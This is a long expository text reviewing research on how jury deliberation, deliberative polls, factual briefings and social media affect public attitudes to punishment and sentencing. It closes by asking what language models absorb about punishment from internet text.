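In some American civil cases, jurors decide how much a defendant should pay in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied these decisions using more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Members recorded their own judgments before the jury discussed the case and agreed on a verdict. The juries' awards showed a severity shift, meaning they were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier judgments.

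Suppose six jurors privately choose awards of $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $1 million. The median, halfway between the two middle figures, is $250,000. If discussion only led the jurors to compromise, they might settle near the median. In a severity shift, they might agree on a higher award, such as $500,000.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. For example, a juror who wants a higher award can say that a large company would hardly notice $250,000, while one who wants a lower award has to defend going easier on a company that the jury already agrees did wrong.

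Discussion generally raised the juries' dollar awards, but when they rated the severity of punishment on a scale instead, it raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. Psychologists call this group polarisation. A group that leans one way tends to move further in that direction, partly because its members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and partly because people like to agree with their group.

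Individual jurors' dollar awards were already erratic, and Sunstein and colleagues found that deliberation made the awards even more erratic.

Dollar awards have no obvious upper limit, whereas rating scales have a fixed top and bottom. Prison terms are more like dollar awards, because they start at zero and can run to decades. Groups that have to agree on a number of months might therefore drift upwards too, but the punitive damages study did not test prison terms. Neither did the Manchester poll, which mostly asked people how far they agreed with general proposals, and someone can become less enthusiastic about "stiffer sentences" without wanting fewer months for any particular burglar.

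In mock criminal trials, where jurors decide only whether the defendant is guilty, discussion has often helped the defence. The psychologists Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr wrote in 1988 that the initial majority usually wins, but jurors who favour acquittal tend to persuade more of the others than an equal number who favour conviction. They traced much of this to the rule that jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. One good doubt can be enough for an acquittal, so jurors who favour conviction have to answer every doubt. When MacCoun and Kerr told mock jurors to use the lower civil standard, under which a claim only has to be more likely true than not, the advantage disappeared.

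A vote to acquit doesn't show that a juror favors mild punishment. A juror who would imprison every burglar for ten years may still acquit a man she thinks the police arrested by mistake. But in both criminal and civil juries, discussion helps the side with the easier argument, and which side that is depends largely on the question the jury is asked.

On the punishment index, 18 of the 20 small groups in Manchester moved towards the middle of the scale. Group polarisation on its own would have made participants harsher, since they arrived strongly in favour of stiffer sentences. Several features of the event could explain the difference. Participants had balanced briefings, trained moderators, and experts and politicians who disagreed with one another, so they heard more than the arguments their own majority favoured. They also did not have to agree on anything, and each filled in a separate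 questionnaire at the end. Nobody has used the Manchester questions to test whether having to agree matters, with similar people discussing the same cases and only some of them required to reach a joint decision.

### How much of the change comes from the discussion?

An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, came closer to isolating the effect of discussion. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes how 133 participants met to discuss whether to expand a local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new commercial developments. All of them received the same briefing materials beforehand. The researchers randomly chose which topic each group discussed first and surveyed everyone after the first session.

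At that point, the people who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it had not changed theirs at all. Both groups had read the briefing and had been looking forward to the event, so neither the reading nor the anticipation could explain the difference. But each session combined small-group talk with questions to experts and advocates, so the design doesn't show which mattered more.

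The effect was smaller for the airport. J-PAL suggests that people had already heard and talked a lot about it, since the region's most popular newspaper had published 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. In Manchester, however, punishment was one of the subjects on which participants changed their answers most, even though crime is always in the news. One possible reason is that crime coverage seldom includes the facts and arguments about prison that the Manchester participants heard, whereas the New Haven newspaper had printed the full range of common views about the airport.

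Even if people do change their minds during a discussion, they may be following the group or its more confident members. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for this in 21 deliberative polls. They treated each group's views on each issue as one case, which gave them 2,601 cases, and put every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1. They then measured three possible distortions:

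- Homogenisation is the spread of opinion in the group before discussion minus the spread afterwards, measured by the standard deviation. A positive number means that members became more alike.
- Polarisation is the change in the group's average, multiplied by +1 if the group began above 0.5 and by −1 if it began below. A positive number means that the group became more extreme.
- Domination is the same change in the average, multiplied by +1 if the advantaged members began above the group's average and by −1 if they began below. Luskin, Sood and colleagues did this separately for men, better-educated people and people with higher incomes, and for all three combined.

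If Ruth's group began at 0.70 in favour of tougher punishment and ended at 0.62, its polarisation score would be −0.08, meaning it became more moderate. If the men in the group had begun at 0.75, the domination score would also be −0.08, because the group moved away from the men's view.

Across the 21 polls there was no strong or regular pattern of any of the three. Groups became very slightly more alike, slightly more moderate, and moved slightly away from the views of their advantaged members. These are averages, so individual groups may still have polarised a good deal while others did the opposite. The results also come from carefully moderated events, and Luskin, Sood and colleagues accept that the design of a discussion affects how much distortion there is. (Fishkin and Luskin also have some stake in the method, since fees from the trademarked name have funded research at their centre.)

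They suggest that people's views become more extreme because they talk mostly to others who agree with them and choose news they like, and that hearing the other side in discussion partly reverses this. In support, they describe a "full-consideration" attitude, the one a person would hold with unlimited information and thought. But nobody can observe that attitude, so the finding that groups became more moderate cannot show that their members moved closer to it.

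In Manchester, people in groups that began more punitive tended to end up slightly more punitive than similar people in milder groups. Luskin and colleagues estimate that moving someone from the mildest group to the harshest would shift their answer by about 7 percent of the scale. The estimate is imprecise, but it is roughly as large as the average participant's change over the weekend. There was little sign of simple conformity, though, as opinions on punishment became more varied in 15 of the 20 groups.

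Another study, *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019), found no polarisation in a large American experiment that randomly assigned people to small groups to discuss government taxes and spending. Random assignment let the researchers estimate how the views of the other members affected each person. People did persuade one another, but not in the pattern that group polarisation would predict.

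Discussion itself may also favour certain values. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accused supporters of deliberation of trying to change political outcomes and called it a "power grab by the articulate class". *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) examined 65 survey questions on which opinion had changed during deliberative polls in several countries, and found that participants tended to move towards more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist views. The researchers did not have the questions on which opinion had stayed the same, so the study shows the direction of change but not how often it happens.

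Such a pattern could mean that better-informed people come to hold those values more often. It could also mean that talking politely with strangers makes some views awkward to express. Gastil and colleagues mention harsh moral judgment of other people as one example, which is a particular problem for discussions of punishment. For example, a man may stop calling for longer sentences because the woman opposite him has a son in prison. Politeness cannot be the whole explanation in Manchester, since support for the death penalty held up and people gave their final answers on paper. But the shift there was small, and politeness could still account for part of it.

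### Recent public discussions of sentencing

In 2023 the House of Commons Justice Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the justice system, held an inquiry into what the public knows and thinks about sentencing. It commissioned a poll of 2,057 adults in England and Wales and worked with Involve, a charity that organises public participation, on a smaller discussion. *Public Understanding of Sentencing* (Osborne, Castell and colleagues, 2023) describes this discussion, in which 25 people met online for three half-day sessions that February and March.

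The organisers chose a varied group and screened out people with particular or emotionally significant experience of the justice system, partly to spare them distress. Participants heard from the Sentencing Council, which writes sentencing guidelines, and from speakers who described the problems facing victims and prisoners. They discussed and ranked the possible aims of sentencing. In the last session they acted as judges in an example case and tried to agree on a sentence.

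Participants ranked protecting the public first. Every group added providing justice for the victim, which was not on the official list of aims, and participants overall ranked it second. Punishing the offender was among the lowest-ranked aims, along with making the offender give something back. These rankings don't tell us how long participants thought sentences should be. Someone who cares mostly about public safety may want a dangerous offender locked up for decades. Participants also did not have time to work out what justice for the victim would mean in practice.

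Before-and-after questionnaires showed the group becoming slightly more lenient about sentencing. Osborne and colleagues warn against assuming that the wider public would do the same, which is sensible with 25 people and no control group. The discussion had a larger effect on whether participants thought public opinion should influence sentencing. At the start, 8 of the 25 thought it should and 17 thought it should not. Afterwards, 17 were in favour and 5 against. Many still preferred to leave individual cases to judges, who have all the facts, but they wanted the public to have a say in sentencing policy.

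According to Russell Webster (2023), who writes about criminal justice, the committee's report that October recommended making such discussions part of how the government develops sentencing policy. Another such discussion followed in early 2025, timed to inform the government's sentencing review, led by the former justice secretary David Gauke. The Prison Reform Trust, a charity that campaigns for less use of prison, describes it in *Citizens panel calls for comprehensive reform to sentencing in England and Wales* (2025). A panel of 15 people deliberated for eleven and a half hours over ten days and heard from seven expert witnesses. They wanted a system that treats everyone fairly, puts public safety first and does better at reforming offenders.

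Both exercises gave participants more time and information than an opinion poll does, but both were too small to estimate how the whole country's views would change. Their main value is in the reasons people gave. In 2023, participants with little prior interest in the subject added the victim to the official aims of sentencing, then worked out which decisions they would rather leave to a judge.

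## Which information changes punitive views, and why?

A weekend of briefings and discussion gives people dozens of facts at once, so researchers cannot tell which ones changed anyone's mind. Experiments that give people one kind of fact at a time make this easier to tell. In several of them, people supported less punishment after being reminded what prison costs, or after reading that longer sentences do little to deter crime. Facts about what courts actually do seem to soften complaints about judges more than they change the sentences people would choose. In some experiments, people became harsher after learning who the offender was.

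### The crime people picture

People asked only about "criminals" may picture worse offenders than the courts usually see. That could explain why the train passengers in Illinois wanted more prison for "the typical burglary" than for one particular young man. *Improving public attitudes to the Criminal Justice System* (Chapman, Mirrlees-Black and Brawn, 2002) gives a better idea of how much the imagined offender matters. It reports how 1,022 people in England and Wales sentenced a burglar called John. Only 9 percent sent him to prison for a first offence, but 56 percent did when interviewers then asked about him as a repeat offender. For Mike, a robber, the figure rose from 21 to 74 percent.

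Two people who agree about both versions of John could therefore give a pollster opposite answers if one pictures the first-time burglar and the other the repeat offender. The survey does not show which version most people have in mind, but Chapman and colleagues note that the public tends to overestimate how much crime is violent, which suggests that people often picture a serious case.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. Courts at the time imprisoned about three in four convicted burglars, so the public was milder towards a repeat burglar than judges were towards burglars in general. Most people who called these courts lenient must also have been wrong about the sentences they gave.

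### What people think courts do

In the same survey, eight in ten people thought that half or fewer of the men convicted of burglary went to prison, when the true figure was 72 percent. Two thirds thought that men convicted of rape got an average of five years or less, when the actual average was eight and a half.

The researchers then gave 220 of these people the correct figures, along with other facts about crime and the courts. Of these, 109 received a 24-page booklet, 37 attended a three-hour seminar, and 74 watched a 37-minute video based on one of the seminars. All three formats gave the chance of prison and the average sentence for John, Mike and a rapist called Frank. Interviewers returned between one and six weeks later.

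Participants now answered an average of 5.9 of eleven factual questions correctly, up from 3.9, where guessing would have scored 3.3. The share who called sentences "about right" rose from 21 to 31 percent. On this question, 28 percent of participants became less punitive and 17 percent more punitive, with no clear difference between the three formats. But participants chose prison for John and Mike about as often as before.

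One would expect that combination if people complain because they underestimate sentences. When Ruth learns that most burglars go to prison, she has less reason to complain about judges, but no reason to change her preferred sentence of eighteen months.

The trial had no control group, however, and some participants who changed their minds credited the news or their own experience. Those who complained most strongly at first also changed their views the most, which would happen even without the booklet if people's answers are partly random. Singer and Cooper (2009), in *Improving Public Confidence in the Criminal Justice System*, later tested a booklet on 2,000 people with a control group. They found that well-presented facts can raise confidence in the system, but people can gain confidence in it without wanting less punishment.

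### What prison costs

People who answer surveys can recommend years in prison without thinking about who pays for them. In *Slippery scales*, Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would choose shorter sentences if they saw the cost. They recruited 234 American adults online and described to them Joseph, a 17-year-old who had sold methamphetamine for $3,000 and had one earlier conviction for possessing it. The maximum sentence was six years in juvenile detention.

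Participants were also randomly assigned to read one, both or neither of two statements. The first was that each year of custody would cost taxpayers $148,000, money that could otherwise pay for services that reduce reoffending. The second was that each year would prevent three violent crimes. People who read about the cost chose 1.96 years of custody on average, compared with 2.75 for those who did not. The statement about prevented crimes made no significant difference.

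Aharoni and colleagues believe that people already consider the benefits of prison but forget the costs. However, they took the figure of three crimes from a small pilot survey of what people already believed, so most readers probably learned nothing new from it, while the $148,000 figure may have been a shock.

Their next experiment, with 301 people, therefore gave no figures. Some participants imagined that a government report had found many negative consequences of custody, and listed three examples themselves. Others did the same for positive consequences, or listed three words with "k" as the third letter. Those who had thought of negative consequences chose 1.74 years, against 2.18 for the positive list and 2.16 for the unrelated words. Only about a quarter of the negative consequences they listed concerned money, and about half concerned harm to the offender. A reminder that custody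 has costs of any kind seems to be enough. (The mention of a government report is itself a piece of information, though, and a fairly pointed one.)

It is unclear which of these prison sentences people really want. In earlier experiments about a home invasion, Aharoni and colleagues told some participants that a third party would pay the whole cost of prison. These participants chose the same sentences as people who had read nothing about cost, so people who aren't told the cost seem to punish as if prison were free.

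Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and Brosnan (2021), in *Correctional “Free Lunch”?*, ran a similar test on 178 American prosecutors, with Joseph now aged 30 and facing up to ten years. Prosecutors who read that prison would cost the county $30,000 to $35,000 a year recommended 2.81 years on average, compared with 3.69 for those who read nothing about money. Those who read that prison would save the same sum by reducing crime recommended 4.00 years, not significantly more than 3.69. The comparison between the cost message and no information is more trustworthy, because the researchers gave the savings message to one whole block of prosecutors instead of assigning it at random.

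Knowing what prison costs may not be enough to make people choose it less often. The annual cost of a prison place surprised many participants in the British trial, and their answers improved more on that question than on any other. Weeks later they still chose prison for John and Mike as often as before. They may have had little room to become milder, since they already chose prison less often than the courts did. But the American participants read about the cost, or listed the consequences, immediately before choosing a sentence, and that timing may matter more than knowing the figure.

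### Whether longer sentences work

Many people want tougher sentences because they expect them to prevent crime. In *Can criminology sway the public?*, Rose, Kuiper and colleagues (2024) asked 330 Americans to imagine making policy for an area with a wave of burglaries, armed robberies or homicides. They could not afford more police but could double the sentences. Half first read a short summary of research, which explained that there is no conclusive evidence that harsher sentences deter offenders, and that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. These are the average levels of support for doubling sentences, on a scale from 1 to 7.

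| Crime | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 4.67 | 2.66 |
| Armed robbery | 5.01 | 3.15 |
| Homicide | 4.88 | 3.37 |

These are large changes, from mild support to opposition. Support fell least for homicide, but the difference between crimes could easily be due to chance. Rose and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the change occurred because people believed less strongly that doubling sentences is effective.

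The wording of the question makes the result less impressive. Rose and colleagues asked participants whether they would double sentences to prevent or reduce the crime effectively. Someone who has just read that this doesn't work can hardly say yes, even if they think burglars deserve twice as long. The summary also covered only deterrence. Prison can also prevent crime by keeping offenders off the streets, and Rose and colleagues describe the evidence on that as more ambiguous. They measured opinions immediately, so the effect may not last. Researchers in the British trial also told participants that prison and community sentences lead to similar reconviction rates, but weeks later only about half answered a question about this correctly, much the same as before.

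*How voluntary sector organisations can influence Public Opinion on Crime* (McNeil, 2025) reports group discussions with 17 people. Those who had started out punitive cared most about evidence that prevention and rehabilitation work, so hearing about poverty and trauma may not be enough to change their minds. The study is tiny, and McNeil is advising charities that want to reduce punitive attitudes. But it suggests that some punitive people mainly want offenders to stop offending, and would accept a milder sentence if it achieved this.

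The death penalty is a harder test, because many supporters think that murderers deserve it whatever its effects. US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in 1972 that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew how it worked. Researchers call this the Marshall hypothesis. Rose and colleagues summarise several experiments that tested it with evidence about deterrence.

In 1976 Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar found that evidence about the death penalty reduced support for it among 200 adults in Massachusetts, especially among those who already opposed it or supported it only moderately. A later study of 700 college students had similar results. But in a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, the evidence moved committed supporters and opponents further apart, and a recent Japanese study found no effect. Marshall seems to have been more right about people with moderate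 views than about firm supporters.

### Who the offender is

A detailed case description introduces a person as well as facts, and people may respond to the person. Testing this requires identifying the offender without revealing anything relevant about him. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) did this and found that people punished identified wrongdoers more than unidentified ones because they felt angrier at them.

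In the experiment in Blanke and Twardawski's *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, participants played a game in which they could share money with their group or keep it. Those who had shared could then spend some of their own money to punish those who had not.

Several later studies found the opposite, that people were milder towards identified offenders. These studies covered minor offences such as littering, as well as accusations of sexual harassment. Blanke and Twardawski think the results differ because the players in the game had lost out personally, while participants in the later studies were onlookers. In another experiment they cite, people punished an identified offender more when they imagined themselves as the victim, and less when they imagined themselves as the offender.

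On this account, Ruth would be milder towards a named burglar who had broken into a stranger's house, and harsher if he had broken into hers. But Blanke and Twardawski based this explanation on existing results, and their paper is a plan for testing it. A 2024 re-analysis of research on identified victims also found signs of publication bias and strong evidence that, on average, people don't help a named victim more than an anonymous one, contrary to what psychologists had believed for decades. So when people choose milder sentences for described offenders, it is probably more because of what they learn about the person than because they have a person in mind.

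Learning about the victim can instead make people more punitive. In the British survey, 54 percent said that courts should take a great deal of notice of a crime's effect on the victim, while 20 percent said the same of the offender's domestic responsibilities. So a victim's statement to the court, like the one the Irish television audience heard, gives people a reason for severity that many of them already accept.

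### Which facts come first

The same facts can also have different effects depending on the order in which people read them. Conder, Jaeger and Lane (2023), in *Law and Order*, gave 132 American adults short descriptions of people who had done something wrong, such as stealing or deliberately tripping a stranger in a café. Some read that the offenders had difficult backgrounds, such as childhood poverty or a brain injury, and others read that they had ordinary backgrounds. Half the participants read about the background before the offence and half afterwards.

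Learning that an offender had a difficult background led people to choose less punishment if they read about it before the offence, but made no significant difference if they read about it afterwards. Both passages were on the screen when participants chose the punishment, so nobody had to rely on memory. Conder and colleagues got the same result with another 316 people, whether the offence was planned or impulsive. They suggest that people who read about the offence first quickly decide what the offender deserves, and give less weight to anything they learn later.

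The order of information may also help explain why the Irish audience did not become milder, since it heard about the rape before it heard about the defendant's childhood. News reports usually begin with the crime too. But Conder and colleagues used brief texts about fairly mild offences, and people who spend a day listening to a case may find it easier to revise a first impression.

### Guessing what the researchers want

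Another possible explanation for many of these results is that participants gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People who read about the high cost of prison and then choose a prison sentence can probably guess what that answer is. Critics made this objection to deliberative polls, and Chapman and colleagues accept that it could apply to their trial. They did not tell participants the trial's purpose, but people who receive an official booklet about how the courts work and are then asked whether the courts are too soft may well work it out.

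Participants who see only one version of the text do not know what the other groups read, which makes guessing harder but not impossible. The experiment by Rose and colleagues is the most exposed to guessing, because its summary pointed clearly towards one answer and the question followed immediately.

The first cost experiment partly guards against the possibility that participants answered to please the researchers. Its statement about prevented crimes was as pointed as its statement about money, so participants who wanted to please should have chosen longer prison sentences after reading about prevented crimes, but they did not.

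The prosecutors are harder still to explain as people trying to please. About three quarters of them disagreed that judges should consider the cost of a sentence, and the cost message still had an effect among those who did not endorse the idea. Fewer than one in twenty mentioned cost when explaining their recommendation. Aharoni and colleagues also let most of them choose a charity to receive a $5 donation. Of those who had read about the cost, 40 percent chose a group that helps offenders return to society, compared with 19 percent of those who had read nothing about money. (The cost message had mentioned such services, which may have put the charity in their minds.)

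The designs that best rule out participants guessing the study's purpose make them pay or hide what the researchers are varying. Small and Loewenstein's players paid their own money to punish someone. In the experiments on order, everyone with a given type of background read the same facts, and nothing in the text hinted that the order mattered.

### Information can also favour prison

The British trial illustrates how much depends on the choice of facts. The booklet, *Catching up with crime and sentencing*, opens with the fact that crime had been falling for several years. It concentrates on facts that were known to surprise people, and the government had a target of raising public confidence in the criminal justice system by 2004. A booklet that opened with the number of burglaries the police never solve would have been just as factual.

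Not all of these facts reduced support for punishment. The trial also gave participants information about life in prison, and a prison governor described it in person at the seminars. The share who thought prison "very effective" at reducing crime rose from 34 to 43 percent, and the share who agreed that offenders come out worse than they went in fell from 72 to 59 percent. Support for community sentences also grew, but by less. People who watched the video also became more likely to say that sentences should depend on the offender's record and the risk of reoffending.

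A developer who wants an AI model to learn from informed people therefore has to decide what to inform them about. If Ruth reads what a year in prison costs just before she sentences the burglar, she will probably choose less than eighteen months. If she reads about the prison's workshops and drug treatment instead, she may decide that eighteen months there would do him good. Both briefings could be accurate, but whoever writes them will still influence her answer.

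## Does online talk about wrongdoing reflect what the public thinks?

Online talk is a poor guide to public opinion. A small minority of users write most of what appears on social media, and likes and shares encourage them to sound outraged. It is less certain that these users also want harsher sentences than other people do, because the best evidence on who posts is about party politics rather than punishment.

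Online text can differ from the public's considered judgment for two reasons. The people who post may not think like everyone else, and even if they do, they mostly post raw opinions, since few people read a court file before commenting on a crime story. Suppose a local newspaper puts the story of Ruth's burglar on Facebook. Ruth thinks the courts are too lenient but never comments, so her view is missing from the thread. If she did comment, she would probably complain about the courts, and nobody would learn that she would give this man eighteen months. Persuading more people like Ruth to post would make the thread more representative of the public, but the comments would still be mostly raw opinions.

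### Who writes the posts

Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10 percent of American Twitter users wrote 80 percent of the country's tweets. On TikTok, Pew Research Center (2024) found that the quarter of American adult users who posted most made 98 percent of the public videos from all such users, about half of whom had never posted one. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10 percent of users produce over 90 percent of political content.

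When a few people write most of the posts, this distorts the picture of public opinion only if they think differently from everyone else. In a town of 100 people, for example, ten might write 80 percent of the posts. If nine of those ten want tougher courts, and so do 45 of the other 90, then 54 percent of the town wants tougher courts. But 82 percent of posts will call for them, assuming everyone's posts reflect their views. If only five of the ten wanted tougher courts, both figures would be 50 percent.

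On many subjects, people who post often may not differ much from people who don't. Pew's Twitter study found only modest differences in many attitudes between frequent and infrequent tweeters, although the frequent tweeters were more likely to be women and to tweet about politics. Partisan feeling is an exception, according to Törnberg (2025). *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* used two large national surveys in which Americans rated how warmly they felt towards each main party. The further apart their two ratings were, the more often they posted about politics on Facebook and Twitter (now X). But strong partisans on both sides post a lot, and they may well disagree about prison.

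Readers can easily mistake the views of a few vocal users for public opinion. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) review the research and argue that the norms people see on social media tend to be more extreme than those offline. Users then get a false idea of what others think, a misperception psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, show how large such a mistake can be. Across three studies with 1,090 Americans, participants guessed on average that about 41 percent of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, meaning one that nine in ten people would find hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. The true figure over eighteen months was 3.1 percent. Those few accounts produced a third of everything on the site, toxic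 or not, so readers may have met them constantly and assumed there were many more. (The 3.1 percent depends on a strict definition. If it is enough for half of readers to find a comment toxic, 33 percent of accounts had posted at least one.)

### How outrage pays

The people who do post may also sound angrier than they otherwise would, because an audience rewards them for it. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied this on Twitter in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They define moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program to recognise it, using 26,000 tweets that people had labelled, then ran the program on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users.

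When a user's outraged tweets earned twice the usual likes and shares, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. Brady and colleagues argue that an effect this small can add up over time and across a network. That is plausible, but their estimate covers only the change from one day of tweeting to the next, and the Twitter data can't prove that the likes and shares caused it.

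Two experiments with 240 people in a simulated version of Twitter give better evidence of cause. In the first, participants scrolled through a feed and then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the rounds went on. People who had seen mostly outraged tweets in the feed started out favouring outrage by about five to one, while those who had seen only neutral tweets started out leaning towards neutral ones. But the researchers had given everyone an incentive to collect likes, so the experiment shows that people can learn what an audience wants, not how much they care about likes in ordinary life.

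Calling for punishment can also make someone look good. *Punitive but discerning* found that American Democrats and Republicans expected people who punished an alleged wrongdoer to gain in reputation, even when it was unclear whether the punishment was deserved, though they expected a larger gain when the case was clear. Some participants expected punishers to gain even though they, the participants, had doubts about the punishment. The cases came from political disputes such as #MeToo, not criminal courts, but the desire to look good could also lead someone to demand a long sentence online while privately unsure about it.

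Readers also overestimate how outraged people are when they tweet about politics. Dolan (2023), in *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*, describes three field studies that William Brady ran with another group of researchers. They messaged people who had just tweeted about American politics and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. The studies included 333 writers, and 650 other people judged the writers' feelings from the tweets. These readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. They judged happiness more accurately, as Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) notes, so they were not exaggerating every emotion.

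The people who wrote the posts answered within fifteen minutes of posting, so they had little time to forget how they had felt, though some may have played down their anger. Readers who often used social media to learn about politics overestimated outrage more. In *Amplification of emotion on social media*, a commentary on the research, Goldenberg and Willer point out that the exaggerations build on one another: people express strong emotion, readers take it for something stronger, and they then overestimate how angry the whole group is.

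Sharing an angry post shows little commitment. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) reports an analysis of over a million posts that linked to Change.org petitions. Outrage helped the petitions spread but did not always bring signatures. Some silent readers may also sympathise with the target of the outrage. The psychologists Sawaoka and Monin ran six experiments, with 3,377 participants, on how people see mass condemnation of an offensive post. Sawaoka told Stanford University (2018) that it was hard not to feel some sympathy for people whom thousands of strangers belittle over a thoughtless joke.

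### Four homicide cases on Twitter

All this concerns politics and outrage in general, but in *140 Characters of Justice?* Ravid and Dror studied tweets about criminal punishment. They collected tweets from the three days before and after a key decision in each of four American homicide cases.

| Defendant | Decision | Tweets analysed | Labelled retributive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey Anthony | Not guilty of murdering her young daughter (2011) | 28,672 | 35% |
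| Aaron Hernandez, football player | Guilty of murder, with an automatic sentence of life without parole (2015) | 6,741 | 21% |
| Kimberly Potter, police officer | Two years in prison for shooting a driver, Daunte Wright; she said she had meant to use her Taser (2022) | 161 | 39% |
| Nikolas Cruz | Jury recommended life without parole, not death, for murdering 17 people at a school (2022) | 126 | 74% |

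Ravid and Dror kept only tweets that expressed some feeling, mainly to remove news reports. For each case, a program sorted the tweets into five topics by finding words that tend to appear together, and the researchers read typical tweets to identify what each topic was about. They then used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to label every tweet about Potter and Cruz and 30 percent of the others by the justification for punishment they expressed. The labels were retributive (offenders should get what they deserve), utilitarian (punishment should do some good, such as deterring crime), expressive (punishment affirms society's rules), restorative (the people affected decide together how to deal with the harm) and none of these.

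Most of the talk was about guilt. Users argued over whether Hernandez could be guilty when there was no murder weapon, or were shocked that Anthony went free. Ravid and Dror also infer from the small number of tweets about the two sentencing decisions that users care more about guilt than punishment. This inference is shaky because the cases differ in much more than the stage they had reached. The way the researchers collected tweets may also explain part of the difference, since 126 tweets is surprisingly few for the deadliest high school shooting in American history.

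When users did discuss punishment, they mostly wanted offenders to get what they deserved, and many thought killers deserved to die. Some said this about Anthony, whom the jury had just acquitted. They seldom explained why. Many were disappointed that the courts had not been harsher. One user wrote that Cruz deserved the death penalty and, in the next sentence, that they did not believe in it; a pollster would have had to record just one of those views.

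The percentages in the table are rough. Three research assistants and one of the researchers labelled a sample of tweets, and their agreement with the model was poor, scoring under 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researcher and the model agreed on whether a tweet was retributive 85 percent of the time, but that figure does not correct for agreement by chance. The model also labelled most of the Anthony and Hernandez tweets expressive, including some that contained a word like "wow" and did not mention punishment.

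Demands for harsh punishment often came with abuse. Misogynist terms were the second most common kind of word in the Anthony tweets about punishment, and tweets demanding harsh treatment for Hernandez often contained racist slurs. But many people who wanted a longer sentence for Potter were protesting against racism. Some pointed out that a white officer had received two years for killing a Black man, while a Black woman had received five for voting while ineligible. So wanting more punishment is not a reliable sign of prejudice.

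Ravid and Dror conclude that social media can help scholars understand how people think about punishment, but they doubt that lawmakers should rely on it. It is unclear whose voices the platforms amplify, and using views expressed there to shape the law could normalize the prejudice mixed in with them. Ravid and Dror are encouraged, though, that retributive views dominated, because earlier experiments had found the same among ordinary people.

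That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because almost any group might talk about just deserts after a notorious killing, and removing unemotional tweets probably removed some calm opinions as well as news. Ravid and Dror did not survey the public about the same cases, so they cannot say whether Twitter users were harsher than the general public. They note that the calls for severity seem to conflict with earlier studies, in which people often chose milder punishments than those set by law.

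### What online talk does better than a survey

People on Twitter write without being asked, so what they say does not depend on the wording or order of a researcher's questions. Ravid and Dror see this as the main attraction of social media, since people in experiments may invent reasons afterwards to justify their answers. Volunteered opinions may also be firmer, as Converse's interviews suggested. Other researchers have used tweets to predict election results fairly well, which would be hard if tweets were unrelated to public opinion.

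Online discussions can also be longer and kinder than these tweets suggest. Twitter users had only 140 characters when they wrote about Anthony and Hernandez. On a forum such as Reddit, someone can describe a case at length, answer questions and argue for mercy. In the data Lee and colleagues used, two thirds of Reddit's content came from accounts that had posted no severely toxic comments. Some of the tweets about the four cases were careful too. One user wondered whether prosecutors could prove that Anthony had planned a killing. Another was glad that a juror had refused to sentence Cruz to death, however terrible the crime, and a third compared Potter to a surgeon who makes an honest mistake.

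A long thread in which people learn the facts and answer each other's arguments can come close to deliberation. But it has no balanced briefing or moderator, and its participants are self-selected.

### The same site, four years later

The people who post can also change quickly. Törnberg estimates that in 2020 Democratic voters' share of political posting on Twitter was about 45 percentage points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024 Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of roughly 50 points, although the electorate had moved far less. Someone comparing political posts from the two years could easily mistake this for a similar shift in public opinion. Meanwhile, more of the youngest and oldest Americans had stopped using social media. People posted less about politics overall, but the most partisan people still posted the most.

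Platforms influence what people write as well as what they read. A ranking algorithm affects how many people see a post and therefore how many likes it can get, so Brady and colleagues argue that users could learn to express more or less outrage if the ranking changed. One person can now also use AI to publish hundreds of fluent comments under different names. The tweets in Ravid and Dror's study and in Brady's all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It is unclear whether AI-written posts have since made online talk about crime harsher or milder.

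## What do language models learn about punishment from internet text?

Language models are punitive in some tests and lenient in others, so they do not simply copy the anger of online comment. They have punished unfairness more readily than people do and predicted harsher reactions to everyday wrongs. But their answers mostly oppose the death penalty, and in one experiment they convicted defendants less often than human jurors did. Pretraining text does affect how a model behaves, although the best evidence comes from an experiment that did not use text about punishment.

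### Why punitive text need not make a punitive model

If the pretraining data include the Facebook thread about Ruth's burglar, with its many demands for a long sentence, they probably also include court judgments on burglary, criminology textbooks and novels with likeable thieves. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, learned from digitised books and Wikipedia as well as a huge collection of web pages.

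Predicting a view is also different from holding it, much as a crime novelist can write a vengeful character without wanting revenge on anyone.

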